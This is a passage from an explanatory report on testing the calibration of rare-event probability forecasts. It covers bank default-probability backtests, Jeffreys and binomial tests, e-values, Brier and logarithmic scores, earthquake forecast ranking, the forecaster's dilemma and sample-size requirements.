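Estimating the slope requires forecasts that differ. If A's forecasts range from 0.4999% to 0.5001%, the standard error of its slope is in the thousands. With no events, the intercept has no finite estimate, because the fit keeps improving as α falls.

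*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) tests two such parameters jointly, using a likelihood ratio that compares how probable the outcomes are before and after the correction. The chi-square reference for this ratio also holds only for large samples, though it can still work much better than the normal approximation. With the intercept alone, B's p-value is 0.00018, very close to the exact 0.00017. But if no event happens, A's p-value is 0.0015, compared with an exact value of 0.0067. An analyst with so few events can't tell in advance whether the approximation will be good.

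A straight line also misses curved patterns of error. Ebrahim and El-Kotory describe the GiViTI test, which replaces the line with a polynomial. In their simulations, it was among the five tests that best combined power with correct error rates, and all five were more powerful than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. But a more flexible curve has more parameters to estimate, and five events are hardly enough to estimate the intercept and slope of a line.

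### Simulating from the forecasts

An analyst can avoid all these approximations by simulating outcomes from the forecasts, as is done for CORP's consistency bands. The analyst computes a statistic, such as Ĉ, Spiegelhalter's z or ECE, for the real record and for R simulated records, then counts the simulated records whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real record's. The p-value is (1 + that count)/(R + 1).

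If the forecasts are correct and the outcomes independent, the real record is another draw from the process that generates the artificial records, so the test is valid however few events there are. With R artificial records, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1), and the analyst needs tens of thousands of records to estimate a probability as small as 0.00017.

Simulation corrects the p-value but doesn't make the statistic more informative. For B, Spiegelhalter's z would now give 0.00017, the same as the exact count. Ĉ with ten groups would give about 0.0045, because dividing five events among ten groups loses part of the evidence they provide together. The fourth forecaster would still pass a simulated version of Spiegelhalter's test.

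### How bank supervisors test default probabilities

Banks in the European Union face this problem every year. A bank that uses its own models to calculate its required capital sorts its borrowers into rating grades and assigns each grade a probability of default. Regulation requires the bank to compare these probabilities regularly with actual defaults, and the safest grades may have few or none.

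The standard binomial test is one-sided, because supervisors worry mainly about banks that understate risk. A grade with n borrowers and a stated probability PD fails at the 5% level if its default rate reaches

PD + 1.645·√[PD(1 − PD)/n].

This formula uses the normal approximation. For B's forecast of 0.05% and a thousand borrowers, the limit is 0.17%, so two defaults are enough to fail. The exact probability of two or more defaults is 9%, nearly twice the intended error rate.

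In its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), the European Central Bank (ECB) recommends a different test, the Jeffreys test, as part of a common set that it asks large banks to report each year. The ECB acknowledges that statistical tests have limitations, especially in small samples.

The Jeffreys test is Bayesian and starts from a prior distribution for the true default probability, equivalent to having already seen half a default and half a non-default. After D defaults among N borrowers, this becomes a beta distribution with parameters D + 0.5 and N − D + 0.5. The p-value is the probability that this distribution gives to values below the stated PD. A small p-value means the true risk is probably higher than the bank said. For B on the record with five events, the p-value is about 0.00005, a third of the exact figure.

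The prior can dominate the Jeffreys test when there are few borrowers. Folpmers (2022), in *Model Validation for Credit Risk*, gives the example of six loans with a stated default probability of 0.03%, the minimum the rules allowed. None of them defaulted, yet the Jeffreys p-value is 4.89%, below the usual 5% limit for a red flag. Six loans provide so little evidence that the prior still makes much higher default rates plausible. A portfolio with no defaults needs seven loans to leave the red zone and 27 to leave the orange zone, which ends at 10%.

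Folpmers thinks a risk manager can reasonably either overrule the flag because it comes from the prior, or accept it as healthy scepticism and require more evidence before assigning anyone the lowest probability. The bank could then merge the grade with the next one, at 0.06% for instance, which would raise the stated risk of the loans.

B would not have this problem after a thousand questions without an event, because its Jeffreys p-value would be 68%. But C would fail the Jeffreys test on a record of any length, even one with no events. The beta distribution gives no probability to values at or below zero, so a stated probability of 0% always has a p-value of zero. The exact test would give C a p-value of 1 on a record with no events. Rejecting C is arguably more sensible, but the Jeffreys test does so because of its prior, not the outcomes.

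Passing either test does not show that a forecast is cautious enough. Tasche (2020), in *Proving prediction prudence*, therefore also recommends a reversed test, in which the null hypothesis is that the stated probability is no higher than the true one. A bank can demonstrate prudence only by rejecting that hypothesis.

With five events, A's forecasts pass the ordinary test, but the record doesn't show that they are prudent, since the probability of five or fewer events is 0.62 if 0.5% is exactly right. Only one event or none would show at the 5% level that A's forecasts are prudent. A record without events would therefore reassure a supervisor, even though it counts against A in a test of calibration. B would pass the ordinary test on that record too, but the probability of no events if 0.05% is exactly right is 0.61, which is far too high to show that B's forecasts are prudent.

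### The European Banking Authority's study

In the European Banking Authority staff paper *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) applied the binomial test across the European Union. They used confidential data on loans to small and medium-sized companies from 2017 to 2024, with 2,250 yearly observations of rating grades at 45 banks. The median grade had 1,140 borrowers and 16 defaults, but at least one in twenty grades had no defaults.

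On average, the banks overstated the risk. Weighted by loan size, the stated probabilities were about 1.5 times the default rates. Even so, 301 of the 2,250 observations failed the test, and these grades held 16.7% of the total exposure (the amount that borrowers owed or could owe).

Casellina and colleagues regard this figure as an upper bound, because the test assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so a well-calibrated grade will exceed the limit more often than it should. Their correction uses a model in which each borrower has a creditworthiness of

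√ρ·y + √(1 − ρ)·u

where y is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and u is the borrower's own luck. A borrower defaults if this sum falls below a threshold. The parameter ρ is the correlation between borrowers. The state of the economy also carries over from year to year, so that this year's y equals ψ times last year's plus a new shock. The corrected test sets its limit at the default rate that a calibrated grade would exceed in only 5% of years under this model.

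For 200 borrowers with a default probability of 5%, the limit is 7.5% if defaults are independent. It rises to 10% if ρ is 5%, and to 13.5% if ψ is also 80%.

One of their simulations matches forecaster A's record, with 1,000 borrowers and a true default probability of 0.5%. When defaults were independent, the binomial test wrongly rejected the grade 6.8% of the time, because of the normal approximation. This rate rose to 16.4% with a ρ of 5%, and to 17.9% with a ψ of 80% as well. In that last case, the corrected test wrongly rejected the grade 5.0% of the time. The Jeffreys test rejected exactly as often as the binomial test in every setting they compared.

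With a ψ of 80%, the correction reduced the failing share of exposure in the real data from 16.7% to 3.5% for a ρ of 5%, and to 2.9% for a ρ of 10%. These parameters came from earlier research. Eight years of data were too few to estimate them, although the data suggested a ψ of about 40%. With that value and a ρ of 1%, the failing share would have been 11.1%. The conclusion about Europe's banks therefore depends heavily on the assumed values of ψ and ρ.

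The study also shows the weakness of a pass-or-fail result. In one grade, 166 of 9,493 borrowers defaulted, a rate of 1.75% against a stated probability of 1.54%. The grade failed, and about €29 billion of loans counted as miscalibrated, but it would have passed if the stated probability had been 0.036 percentage points higher. Casellina and colleagues therefore also calculated that recalibration would reduce the banks' capital ratios by about 0.10 percentage points under the ordinary test and 0.04 under the corrected one.

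### Betting against a forecast

All the tests so far assume that the analyst decides in advance when to evaluate the record. In practice, people check the record repeatedly and may announce a verdict when it looks bad for the forecaster. Suppose B is right and an analyst applies the exact one-sided test after every question. A single event among the first 102 questions would lead the analyst to reject B. Over a thousand questions, the chance of rejecting B at some point would be about 9%, above the intended maximum of 5%.

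E-values solve this problem. Suppose a sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against B's 0.05% on every question, using 0.5% as the alternative. Henzi, Puke and colleagues give the payoffs for such a bet, where P is the forecast and q the alternative:

- if the event happens, the money is multiplied by q/P, which is 0.5/0.05 = 10
- if it does not, the money is multiplied by (1 − q)/(1 − P), which is 0.995/0.9995, or about 0.9955.

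If B's forecast is correct, the average multiplier is

0.0005 × 10 + 0.9995 × 0.9955 = 1,

so the sceptic can't expect to gain. The money at any point is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the forecasts are correct. A large e-value is therefore evidence against them. After five events in a thousand questions, it is

10⁵ × 0.9955⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 1,100.

Without any events, the sceptic would be left with about 0.011. For C the multiplier for an event is infinite.

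An e-value of 20 corresponds to a test at the 5% level. To see why, suppose the sceptic stops as soon as the money reaches 20. Stopping cannot make a fair game profitable, so the expected final amount is still at most 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were greater than 5%, that outcome alone would push the expected amount above 20 × 0.05 = 1. The chance is therefore at most 5%, however long the game lasts and however often anyone looks. This is Ville's inequality.

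A bet against B reaches 20 if two events occur within the first 358 questions, or three within the first 869. A sceptic can also bet on 0.05% against A's 0.5%, gaining a little on each question without an event. If no events occur, this bet reaches 20 after 664 questions and about 91 after 1,000.

E-values allow repeated checking, but the reciprocal of an e-value, though a valid p-value, is conservative. For B it is about 0.0009, five times the exact test's 0.00017.

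The sceptic also has to choose the alternative before seeing the outcome. The choice can depend on earlier results, but a bet gains on average only if the alternative lies on the same side of the forecast as the truth. A sceptic unsure how far B is off can divide the money among several bets, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. With equal shares on 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%, five events would give an e-value of about 380.

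The calculation also assumes that each outcome is known before the next bet. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that repeatedly checking the simple product is no longer valid when forecasts are made more than one step ahead. If someone forecasts every month whether a disaster will happen in the next twelve, one disaster could count as an event in up to twelve overlapping questions, and multiplying by 10 each time would greatly exaggerate the evidence. The paper discusses two fixes, a stricter stopping rule and a modified product. The modified product grows much more slowly, so the test loses power.

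### Testing scores and whole distributions

Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, use e-values to compare two forecasters. In a simulation they found that common tests of whether one forecaster is better, run at the 5% level, made false rejections up to 15% of the time when the analyst could choose when to stop. Their method works with any proper score. The null hypothesis is that forecast p does at least as well as forecast q, and the e-value for one question is

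1 + λ × (score of p − score of q)/(largest possible loss from the bet)

where λ is the fraction of the money that the sceptic stakes. A lower score is better, so the sceptic gains when p does worse than q. Because the difference is divided by the largest possible loss, the money can never become negative.

This null hypothesis is weaker than calibration, because B can be wrong and still be better than A. Under the Brier score, B's forecast of 0.05% does better on average than A's 0.5% whenever the true risk is below the midpoint, 0.275%. A sceptic who bets on a true risk of 0.5% is therefore betting against 0.275% instead of 0.05%, and an event multiplies the sceptic's money by only 1.8. After five events the e-value is 2.1 under the Brier score and 5.2 under the logarithmic score. So the record that gives an e-value of 1,100 against B's calibration is only weak evidence that A is the better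 forecaster.

Henzi and Ziegel also test the stricter hypothesis that B does at least as well as A under every proper score. The best bet against this hypothesis is the likelihood ratio, which is also the bet against B's calibration and again gives 1,100. They note that their tests have less power than fixed-sample tests, although both kinds reached the same conclusions in a study of rainfall forecasts.

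*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) extends the method to forecasts of a quantity, such as the amount of rain or the number of deaths in an epidemic. The forecaster states a probability distribution, and the analyst records where the outcome falls in it, from 0 for the bottom to 1 for the top. If the forecasts are calibrated, these positions are spread evenly, so 10% of outcomes should fall in the top tenth of their distributions. The sceptic bets that some positions will be more common than others.

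They give the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions are biased in one direction for six months and in the other for the next six. A test at the end of the year could miss this because the two biases cancel out. A sceptic who monitors the e-value can reject calibration during the first six months without having planned to stop then.

A yes/no forecast is a special case. B's distribution has "no" in the bottom 99.95% and "yes" in the top 0.05%, and the analyst picks a random position within the part that occurred. A bet that outcomes will fall in the top 0.05% ten times as often as B implies is the same as the bet described above. Forecasts of a quantity can provide more evidence, because every outcome has an informative position, even if no catastrophe occurs. But most of these outcomes are ordinary, and a forecaster can be well calibrated about them while badly misjudging the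 extreme tail.

### Letting the data choose the bet

Henzi, Puke and colleagues replace the Hosmer-Lemeshow test with an e-value test that needs neither bins nor an alternative chosen in advance. They split the record at random into two halves and fit a curve to the first half by isotonic regression, the method CORP uses. The curve's values serve as the alternative probabilities for bets on the second half. They repeat this with many random splits and average the e-values.

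They set each level of the fitted curve to (number of events + 0.5)/(number of forecasts + 1) instead of the raw frequency. This adjustment is essential for rare events because, without it, a first half with no events would lead the sceptic to bet on 0%, and one event in the second half would wipe out the stake.

In simulations with 1,024 to 8,192 cases, the new test wrongly rejected calibrated forecasts at most 1.0% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 6.2% for the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow test. It was less likely to detect real errors, because it tests the forecasts on only half the data and needs the other half to estimate the alternative. Henzi, Puke and colleagues don't consider this a serious drawback, since people often use the Hosmer-Lemeshow test on very large data sets, where it rejects even acceptable models.

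With five events the loss of power matters much more, but the test still correctly rejects B and not A if the analyst rounds A's forecasts to 0.5% and B's to 0.05%. The e-value, averaged over all possible splits, is about 94 against B and 0.6 against A. A sceptic who had known to bet on 0.5% would have obtained an e-value of 1,100 against B. If no event happened, the e-value against A would be 7.4, below the threshold of 20, although the exact test rejects A on the same record.

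## Can proper scoring rules tell which forecaster is better when events are few?

Proper scoring rules rank forecasters correctly on average and don't require bins. With few events, though, the worse forecaster can easily get the better score by luck. On the record with five events, A (who forecasts about 0.5%) scores better than B (about 0.05%), but the difference is small and could be due to chance.

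### A good score is not a calibration verdict

The next table shows the two usual scores on that record. Lower is better.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.5%) | 0.004975 | 0.0315 |
| B (0.05%) | 0.004995 | 0.0385 |
| C (0%) | 0.005000 | infinite |

B's Brier score is worse than A's by 0.00002, or 0.4% of A's score. Its logarithmic score is worse by 0.007, or 22%.

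The fourth forecaster, who swaps risks of 0.1% and 0.9%, also does worse than A on average under both scores. The gap is more than twice as large as B's under the Brier score and almost the same as B's under the logarithmic score.

A proper score rewards discrimination as well as calibration, so a miscalibrated forecaster can beat a calibrated one. Suppose half the questions carry a risk of 0.1% and half 0.9%, and a forecaster overstates every risk by half, giving 0.15% and 1.35%. These forecasts imply 7.5 events per 1,000 questions, while the true probabilities imply five. Yet their expected Brier score is only 10 millionths worse than that of the true probabilities, while A's, with 0.5% for every question, is 16 millionths worse. The logarithmic score ranks them in the same order. Measuring calibration alone requires decomposing the score, and the resulting calibration estimate is again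 noisy.

### How many events each score needs

A's forecasts are nearly constant, and so are B's, so only the number of events affects which of them gets the better score. Under the Brier score, each event adds

0.9995² − 0.995² = 0.008975

more to B's total than to A's. Each question without an event adds 0.005² − 0.0005² = 0.00002475 more to A's. One event therefore outweighs 363 questions without one, and the two forecasters tie at 2.75 events in a thousand questions. This is midway between the 0.5 events that B's forecasts imply and the five that A's imply.

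Under the logarithmic score, each event raises B's penalty by ln 10, or 2.303, more than A's, and each question without an event raises A's penalty by 0.00451 more than B's. One event therefore outweighs 510 questions without one, and the two forecasters would tie at 1.96 events.

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| B gets the better score with | 2 events or fewer | 1 event or none |
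| Chance of this if A is right | 12% | 4% |
| Chance that A gets the better score if B is right | 1.4% | 9% |

The logarithmic score ranks A above B after fewer events, so it gives the wrong ranking less often when A is right and more often when B is right. It does not use more information from the outcomes, because both scores depend only on the number of events.

The Brier and logarithmic scores have different break-even points because they give different weights to the decisions a forecast might guide. Suppose a precaution costs a fraction c of the loss it would prevent, and people take it whenever the forecast probability is at least c. A false alarm then costs c, and a missed event costs 1 − c, the loss minus the price of the precaution. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to interpret both scores. The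 Brier score is proportional to the average cost of these errors when every value of c between 0 and 1 has equal weight. The logarithmic score weights each value by 1/[c(1 − c)], so values close to 0 or 1 count much more.

A and B lead to different decisions only if c lies between 0.05% and 0.5%. People who follow A then always take the precaution, and people who follow B never do. With K events in a thousand questions, following A is cheaper if

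K(1 − c) > (1,000 − K)c,

which simplifies to c < K/1,000. With two events, A is the better guide for values of c below 0.2% and B for values above. Most of the range from 0.05% to 0.5% lies above 0.2%, so B gets the better Brier score. The logarithmic score gives more weight to the lower part, and A comes out narrowly ahead.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) recommends plotting this comparison at every threshold, in what it calls a Murphy diagram, instead of relying on one score. For A and B, the diagram would show that the choice of proper score matters only if there are one to four events. With no events, B does better at every threshold where the two disagree, and with five or more, A does. The Brier and logarithmic scores disagree only when there are exactly two events, which happens about 8% of the time if A is right.

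### Which score suits rare events?

A and B lead to different decisions only when c falls in a range that covers less than half a percent of the scale that the Brier score averages over. On the log-odds scale that the logarithmic score uses, that range is as wide as the one from 24% to 76%. A tenfold error near zero therefore barely affects the Brier score but strongly affects the logarithmic score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) accordingly recommends the logarithmic score for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

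The scores also differ in how they treat overestimates and underestimates. When two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, their expected Brier scores are equal. Machete (2011) proves in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that the forecast closer to 50% has the better expected logarithmic score. If the true probability is 0.5%, for example, a forecast of 0.95% scores better than one of 0.05%. The reverse is true under the spherical score, a less common proper rule that divides the probability given to the outcome by the length of the whole forecast vector. Machete therefore suggests choosing the score according to which error does more harm. He recommends the logarithmic score for droughts in the UK, where an underestimate could leave water companies unprepared, and the spherical score for extreme inflation, where an overestimate could set off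 panic buying.

Jewson argues for replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score because the latter measures likelihood, the probability that a forecaster gave to everything that happened. On the record with five events, B's total logarithmic penalty is 7.02 higher than A's. This difference is the natural logarithm of the e-value of about 1,100 against B's calibration.

However, Jewson overstates the case when he says that the likelihood favours a 25% forecast over a 0% forecast in every sample. If the event never happens, the 0% forecaster gave the observed record a probability of 1, the highest possible likelihood. C would have a perfect score on a thousand questions without an event, under both the logarithmic and Brier scores.

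The main objection to the logarithmic score is that a single forecast can decide the ranking. Suppose a forecaster agrees with A on 999 questions but gives one of the five events a probability of one in a million. The penalty for that event is 13.8 instead of 5.3. The extra 8.5 is more than B's deficit, so this forecaster ranks below B, who understated all thousand risks. Under the Brier score, the same mistake adds only about half of B's deficit. If the forecast is 0% and the event happens, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, whatever the other 999 forecasts were. Machete answers that nobody should give zero probability to something that can happen, and cites Laplace's rule of succession, which never assigns zero to a possible event however long it has failed to occur.

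An analyst can limit the penalty by choosing a minimum forecast and raising any forecast below it to that minimum. On the record with five events, C would score 0.046 with a minimum of 0.01% and 0.069 with a minimum of 0.0001%. C would rank below B either way, but the size of the gap would depend on the minimum, so the analyst should choose the minimum before seeing the outcomes.

Flores and colleagues set such limits by averaging the loss from decisions only over a plausible range of c, which has the same effect as moving every forecast outside the range to its nearest end. In their breast cancer example, guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk of somewhere between 1.66% and 3%. Of the four models they compared, the one tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the best score within the range that matters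 for treatment (0.000545, against 0.000662).

The bounded scores are proper but not strictly proper, because two forecasts beyond the same end of the range get the same score. They also don't help to tell whether A or B is better. If both forecasts lie within the range, the bounded Brier score multiplies the difference between their scores by a constant. This makes the difference look bigger, but the break-even point is still 2.75 events and the risk of a wrong ranking is still 12%.

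For forecasts of catastrophic risk, the logarithmic score with a minimum fixed in advance is the better main measure, because understating a risk tenfold matters so much. Reporting the Brier score alongside it is useful for showing whether one or two forecasts caused the result.

### Ranking earthquake forecasts

Seismologists face the same problem when they compare forecasts of large earthquakes. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues studied it in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), using a true probability of 0.1%. They chose this figure to resemble the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 earthquake there.

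They compared the Brier and logarithmic scores with the parimutuel gambling score, which the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international testing project, had used to rank models. Under this score, forecasters bet against one another. If the event happens, a forecaster with probability p wins p/p̄ − 1, where p̄ is the average of all the competing forecasts. If it doesn't, the forecaster wins (1 − p)/(1 − p̄) − 1. When the true probability is q, the expected winnings are

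(p − p̄)(q − p̄)/[p̄(1 − p̄)].

If the average forecast is above the truth, the second bracket is negative, and a forecaster does best by bidding as low as possible. The score is proper when two forecasters compete directly. It is improper when three or more compete, or when the analyst ranks several models by their winnings against a common reference. Among A, B and C, the average forecast is 0.18% and A has the highest expected winnings. If a fourth forecaster joined with a forecast of 5%, the average would rise to 1.4% and C would have the highest expected winnings.

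Serafini and colleagues also considered that the data might not show which forecast is better. They compared a forecast of 0.1% with one a third as large, using 10,000 places where an earthquake might occur. From the number of events, they calculated an exact 95% interval for the true probability and converted its ends into expected score differences. They preferred a forecast only if the whole interval favoured it. In the next table, the reference forecast for the gambling score is 0.5%.

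| True probability | Result | Brier | Logarithmic | Gambling, against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Prefers the correct forecast | 21% | 30% | 0% |
| | No preference | 79% | 70% | 67% |
| | Prefers the wrong forecast | 0.05% | 0.05% | 33% |
| 0.033% | Prefers the correct forecast | 15% | 15% | 99% |
| | No preference | 85% | 85% | 1% |

With ten events expected under one forecast and about three under the other, the proper scores almost never favoured the wrong forecast, but usually they did not show which was better. The gambling score appears to perform well in the lower rows only because, with this reference, it favours low forecasts whether or not they are right.

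The same procedure favors neither A nor B on the record with five events. The exact interval for the event's probability runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, which includes the break-even rates of both the Brier score (0.275%) and the logarithmic score (0.196%). Favoring A would take at least seven events under the Brier score, or six under the logarithmic score. If A is right, the probabilities of seeing at least that many are 24% and 38%, respectively. The procedure cannot favor B with a thousand questions, because even with no events the interval extends up to 0.37%, which is above both break-even rates.

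### Testing the difference between two scores

Analysts more often use a paired test. They subtract one forecaster's score from the other's on every question, which removes variation due to question difficulty. They then divide the average difference by its standard error. The Diebold-Mariano test, common in economics, does this with a standard error that can allow for correlation between successive differences, and treats the ratio as normally distributed.

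For A and B, the difference takes only two values, one for events and one for non-events. The ratio simplifies to approximately

t = (K − K*)/√K

where K is the number of events and K* is the break-even number. With five events, t is 1.0 under the Brier score and 1.4 under the logarithmic score. Both are below 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The exact probability of five or more events at the break-even rate is 14% for the Brier score and 4.9% for the logarithmic score, so the normal approximation hides how close the second result is to the threshold.

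The approximation is worse when there are fewer events. Suppose the true probability is 0.275%, so that A and B have the same expected Brier score. After a single event, t is −1.75, which counts as significant evidence for B. With no events, all the differences are identical, so the estimated standard error is zero and t is infinite. The test therefore wrongly favours B whenever there is one event or none, which has a probability of 24%, almost five times the 5% the test is supposed to allow. It wrongly favours A only when there are at least eight events, which has a probability of 0.7%.

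The analyst estimates the noise from the same few events used to compare the forecasters. If the record happens to contain unusually few events, the lower forecast looks better and the estimated noise is too small. For forecasts of catastrophic risk, this bias favours whoever gives the lower probability.

Serafini and colleagues checked the normal approximation on a more realistic case, comparing a five-year forecast for 8,993 map cells in Italy with scaled versions of itself. Nominal 95% intervals for the logarithmic score difference contained the true value between 88% and 96% of the time. For the Brier score, the intervals were too narrow in some comparisons and too wide in others, and Serafini and colleagues concluded that the approximation was unusable. The betting tests that Henzi and Ziegel proposed do not use this approximation.

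### Skill scores

Raw scores also depend heavily on what is being forecast. Hoessly compares a simulated model that gives the true probability that each person smokes with one that overstates each person's risk of osteoporosis by 10 percentage points. The biased model gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.064 against 0.168, because osteoporosis is much rarer than smoking. For the same reason, it is unsafe to use the Brier score to compare earthquake models that cover entirely different areas, a use that Serafini and colleagues suggest. The model for the quieter area would tend to look better, whatever its quality.

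Skill scores are meant to put results on a common scale. The formula is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score)/(reference score)

where the reference is usually someone who always states the base rate. The result is 100% for a forecaster who gives every event 100% and every non-event 0%, and 0% for one who does no better than the reference. On the record with five events, A has a skill of zero. B's is −0.4% under the Brier score and −22% under the logarithmic score, and C's is −0.5% and minus infinity.

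Even excellent forecasts of rare events have little Brier skill. If half the questions carry a risk of 0.1% and half 0.9%, a forecaster who knows which are which has an expected Brier skill of about 0.3%. The expected skill under the logarithmic score is about 6%. Chance can easily make such small values negative. Hoessly simulated perfect forecasts for 300 cases with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 20%, and they scored worse than the base rate about 6% of the time.

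The usual reference is also set in hindsight, at the base rate of the record itself. No constant forecast can beat it, and A ties with it only if exactly five events occur. With two events, A's Brier skill is −0.45%. With none, the reference score is zero, and skill is undefined because its formula divides by that score.

Dividing by the reference score also gives forecasters an incentive to misreport, even though the Brier score is proper. The reference score is smallest on records with few events, so those records have the most influence on the average skill, and low forecasts do best on them. If records with no events are excluded, a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.5% maximizes expected Brier skill over a thousand questions by reporting about 0.39%. Subtracting the reference score instead of dividing by it removes this incentive. The forecaster can't influence the reference score,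 so the difference is still proper.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis. It also describes the L'Aquila earthquake, after which an Italian court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Higher courts later acquitted the scientists.

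Judging forecasters only on cases where the event happened rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster gives all thousand questions a 50% probability. On the five where the event happened, this forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 and A's is 0.99. On the full record, this forecaster's score is still 0.25, but A's is 0.005. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that an exaggerated warning carries no risk under this kind of review, because nobody examines it unless the disaster occurs.

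Giving positives extra weight has the same effect in a milder form. If a positive counts w times as much as a negative, a forecaster who believes the probability is q gets the best expected score by reporting

wq/(wq + 1 − q).

If q is 0.5% and positives are weighted a hundred times as heavily as negatives, the report with the best expected score is 33%. An analyst can safely select cases by forecast, for example by keeping every question to which someone gave more than 1%, but not by outcome.

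Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the dilemma with simulated forecasts of a quantity. An "ideal" forecaster knew the true distribution of each outcome, and an "extremist" shifted that distribution upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. Over all cases, the average logarithmic score, where lower is better, was 1.22 for the ideal forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist did better, scoring 1.88 against the ideal forecaster's 2.30.

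Weighted proper scores emphasize extremes without selecting cases by their outcomes. For a quantity such as the number of deaths in an epidemic, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the Brier score for whether the outcome exceeds a threshold z and sums it over all thresholds. A threshold-weighted version multiplies each Brier score by a weight w(z), which might be zero below 100,000 deaths and one above. Every case still counts because the weight depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, so a forecaster who predicts calamity every year gets a worse score in each year without one. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster again did far better on this score, with 0.018 against 0.575.

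In *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*, Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) compare threshold weighting with outcome weighting, which also gives a proper score. The outcome-weighted score uses only cases above the threshold and evaluates the forecast distribution on the assumption that the threshold has been passed. It measures how well a forecaster predicts the severity of a disaster but ignores the forecast probability that one will happen. Two forecasters who agreed about the severity of an epidemic would get the same score even if one gave it ten times the probability that the other did. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend threshold weighting or a related method for high-impact events. If the only question is whether the event happens, an ordinary proper score over all the cases is enough.

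Weighting a score toward rare events does not make up for a shortage of them. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal distribution with a wrong one that had heavier tails, and chose the sample size so that about five outcomes would fall in the tail. For extreme tails, Diebold-Mariano tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score detected the wrong forecast much more often than tests based on weighted scores. For some less extreme thresholds, the weighted tests also made too many false rejections. They explain the ordinary score's advantage by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. If one of two forecasts is correct, the most powerful test uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole record, and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their total logarithmic scores.

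## How many events does a calibration verdict need?

The number of events needed depends on how wrong the forecasts are and what the analyst wants to show. With a record long enough for about three events, an analyst can usually detect a tenfold understatement of a risk. Detecting a twofold understatement takes about 18 events, and estimating a full calibration curve takes 100 to 200 or more. More questions help mainly because they bring more events.

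### Why events matter more than questions

Suppose n independent questions each have a small probability p. The number of events averages np, with a standard deviation of about √(np). As a share of the average, the count therefore varies by

√(np)/(np) = 1/√(np).

This formula depends only on the expected number of events, np. The relative uncertainty is about 45% with five expected events and 10% with a hundred.

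Five events in a thousand questions give an estimated probability of 0.5%, and five in a million give 0.0005%. In both cases the exact 95% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to 2.3 times it. The extra 999,000 questions show that the risk is much smaller, but they don't reduce the relative uncertainty.

### Exposing a forecast that is too low

Power is the probability that a test detects a given degree of miscalibration, and researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose a forecaster says 0.1% on every question and the true probability is 1%. The analyst uses the exact count test, one-sided at the 5% level.

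With 300 questions, the forecasts imply an expected 0.3 events. If they are right, the probability of two or more events is 3.7%, so two events are enough to reject them. One event is not enough, because the probability of at least one is 26%. At the true probability of 1% per question, the expected number of events is three, and the probability of seeing at least two, and therefore rejecting the forecasts, is 80%.

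The next table repeats the calculation for smaller errors. In every row the forecaster says 0.1% and the power is about 80%.

| True probability | Questions needed | Events the forecasts imply | Events expected in truth | Events needed to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 times the forecast) | 300 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5% (5 times) | 1,100 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.3% (3 times) | 3,000 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
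| 0.2% (2 times) | 9,000 | 9 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.15% (1.5 times) | 30,000 | 30 | 45 | 40 |

A short formula comes within about 10% of these figures. The square root of a count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the average count. If the truth is r times the forecast p, the two square roots must therefore differ by about half of 1.645 + 0.842, the normal values for a 5% error rate and 80% power. Solving for n gives

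n ≈ 1.55/[p(√r − 1)²].

Because n is proportional to 1/p, a forecast of 0.01% needs ten times as many questions as a forecast of 0.1%. B says 0.05% when the truth is 0.5%, and detecting that error takes about 600 questions, so the thousand in the example are enough, with a power of 88%. If A's 0.5% were half the true risk, a test with the same thousand questions would detect the error only 54% of the time.

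The experts' median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. If they answered the same question every year, it would take about a century to detect a tenfold understatement of the risk and 3,000 years to detect a twofold one.

Dividing the record into groups raises the requirement further. Blöchlinger, in *Validation of Default Probabilities*, notes that the usual chi-square approximation needs at least five expected defaults in each group. A group of very safe borrowers with an average forecast of 0.02% would therefore need 25,000 observations.

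### When nothing happens

A record with no events can still count against a forecast, but only if the forecast is too high. The probability of no events in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest probability that a one-sided test would not reject:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. A thousand questions without an event rule out probabilities above about 0.3%. To reject 0.1% as too high, an analyst needs 2,995 questions without a single event. (Allowing only 2.5% in each direction, as a two-sided test does, raises this to about 3,700.)

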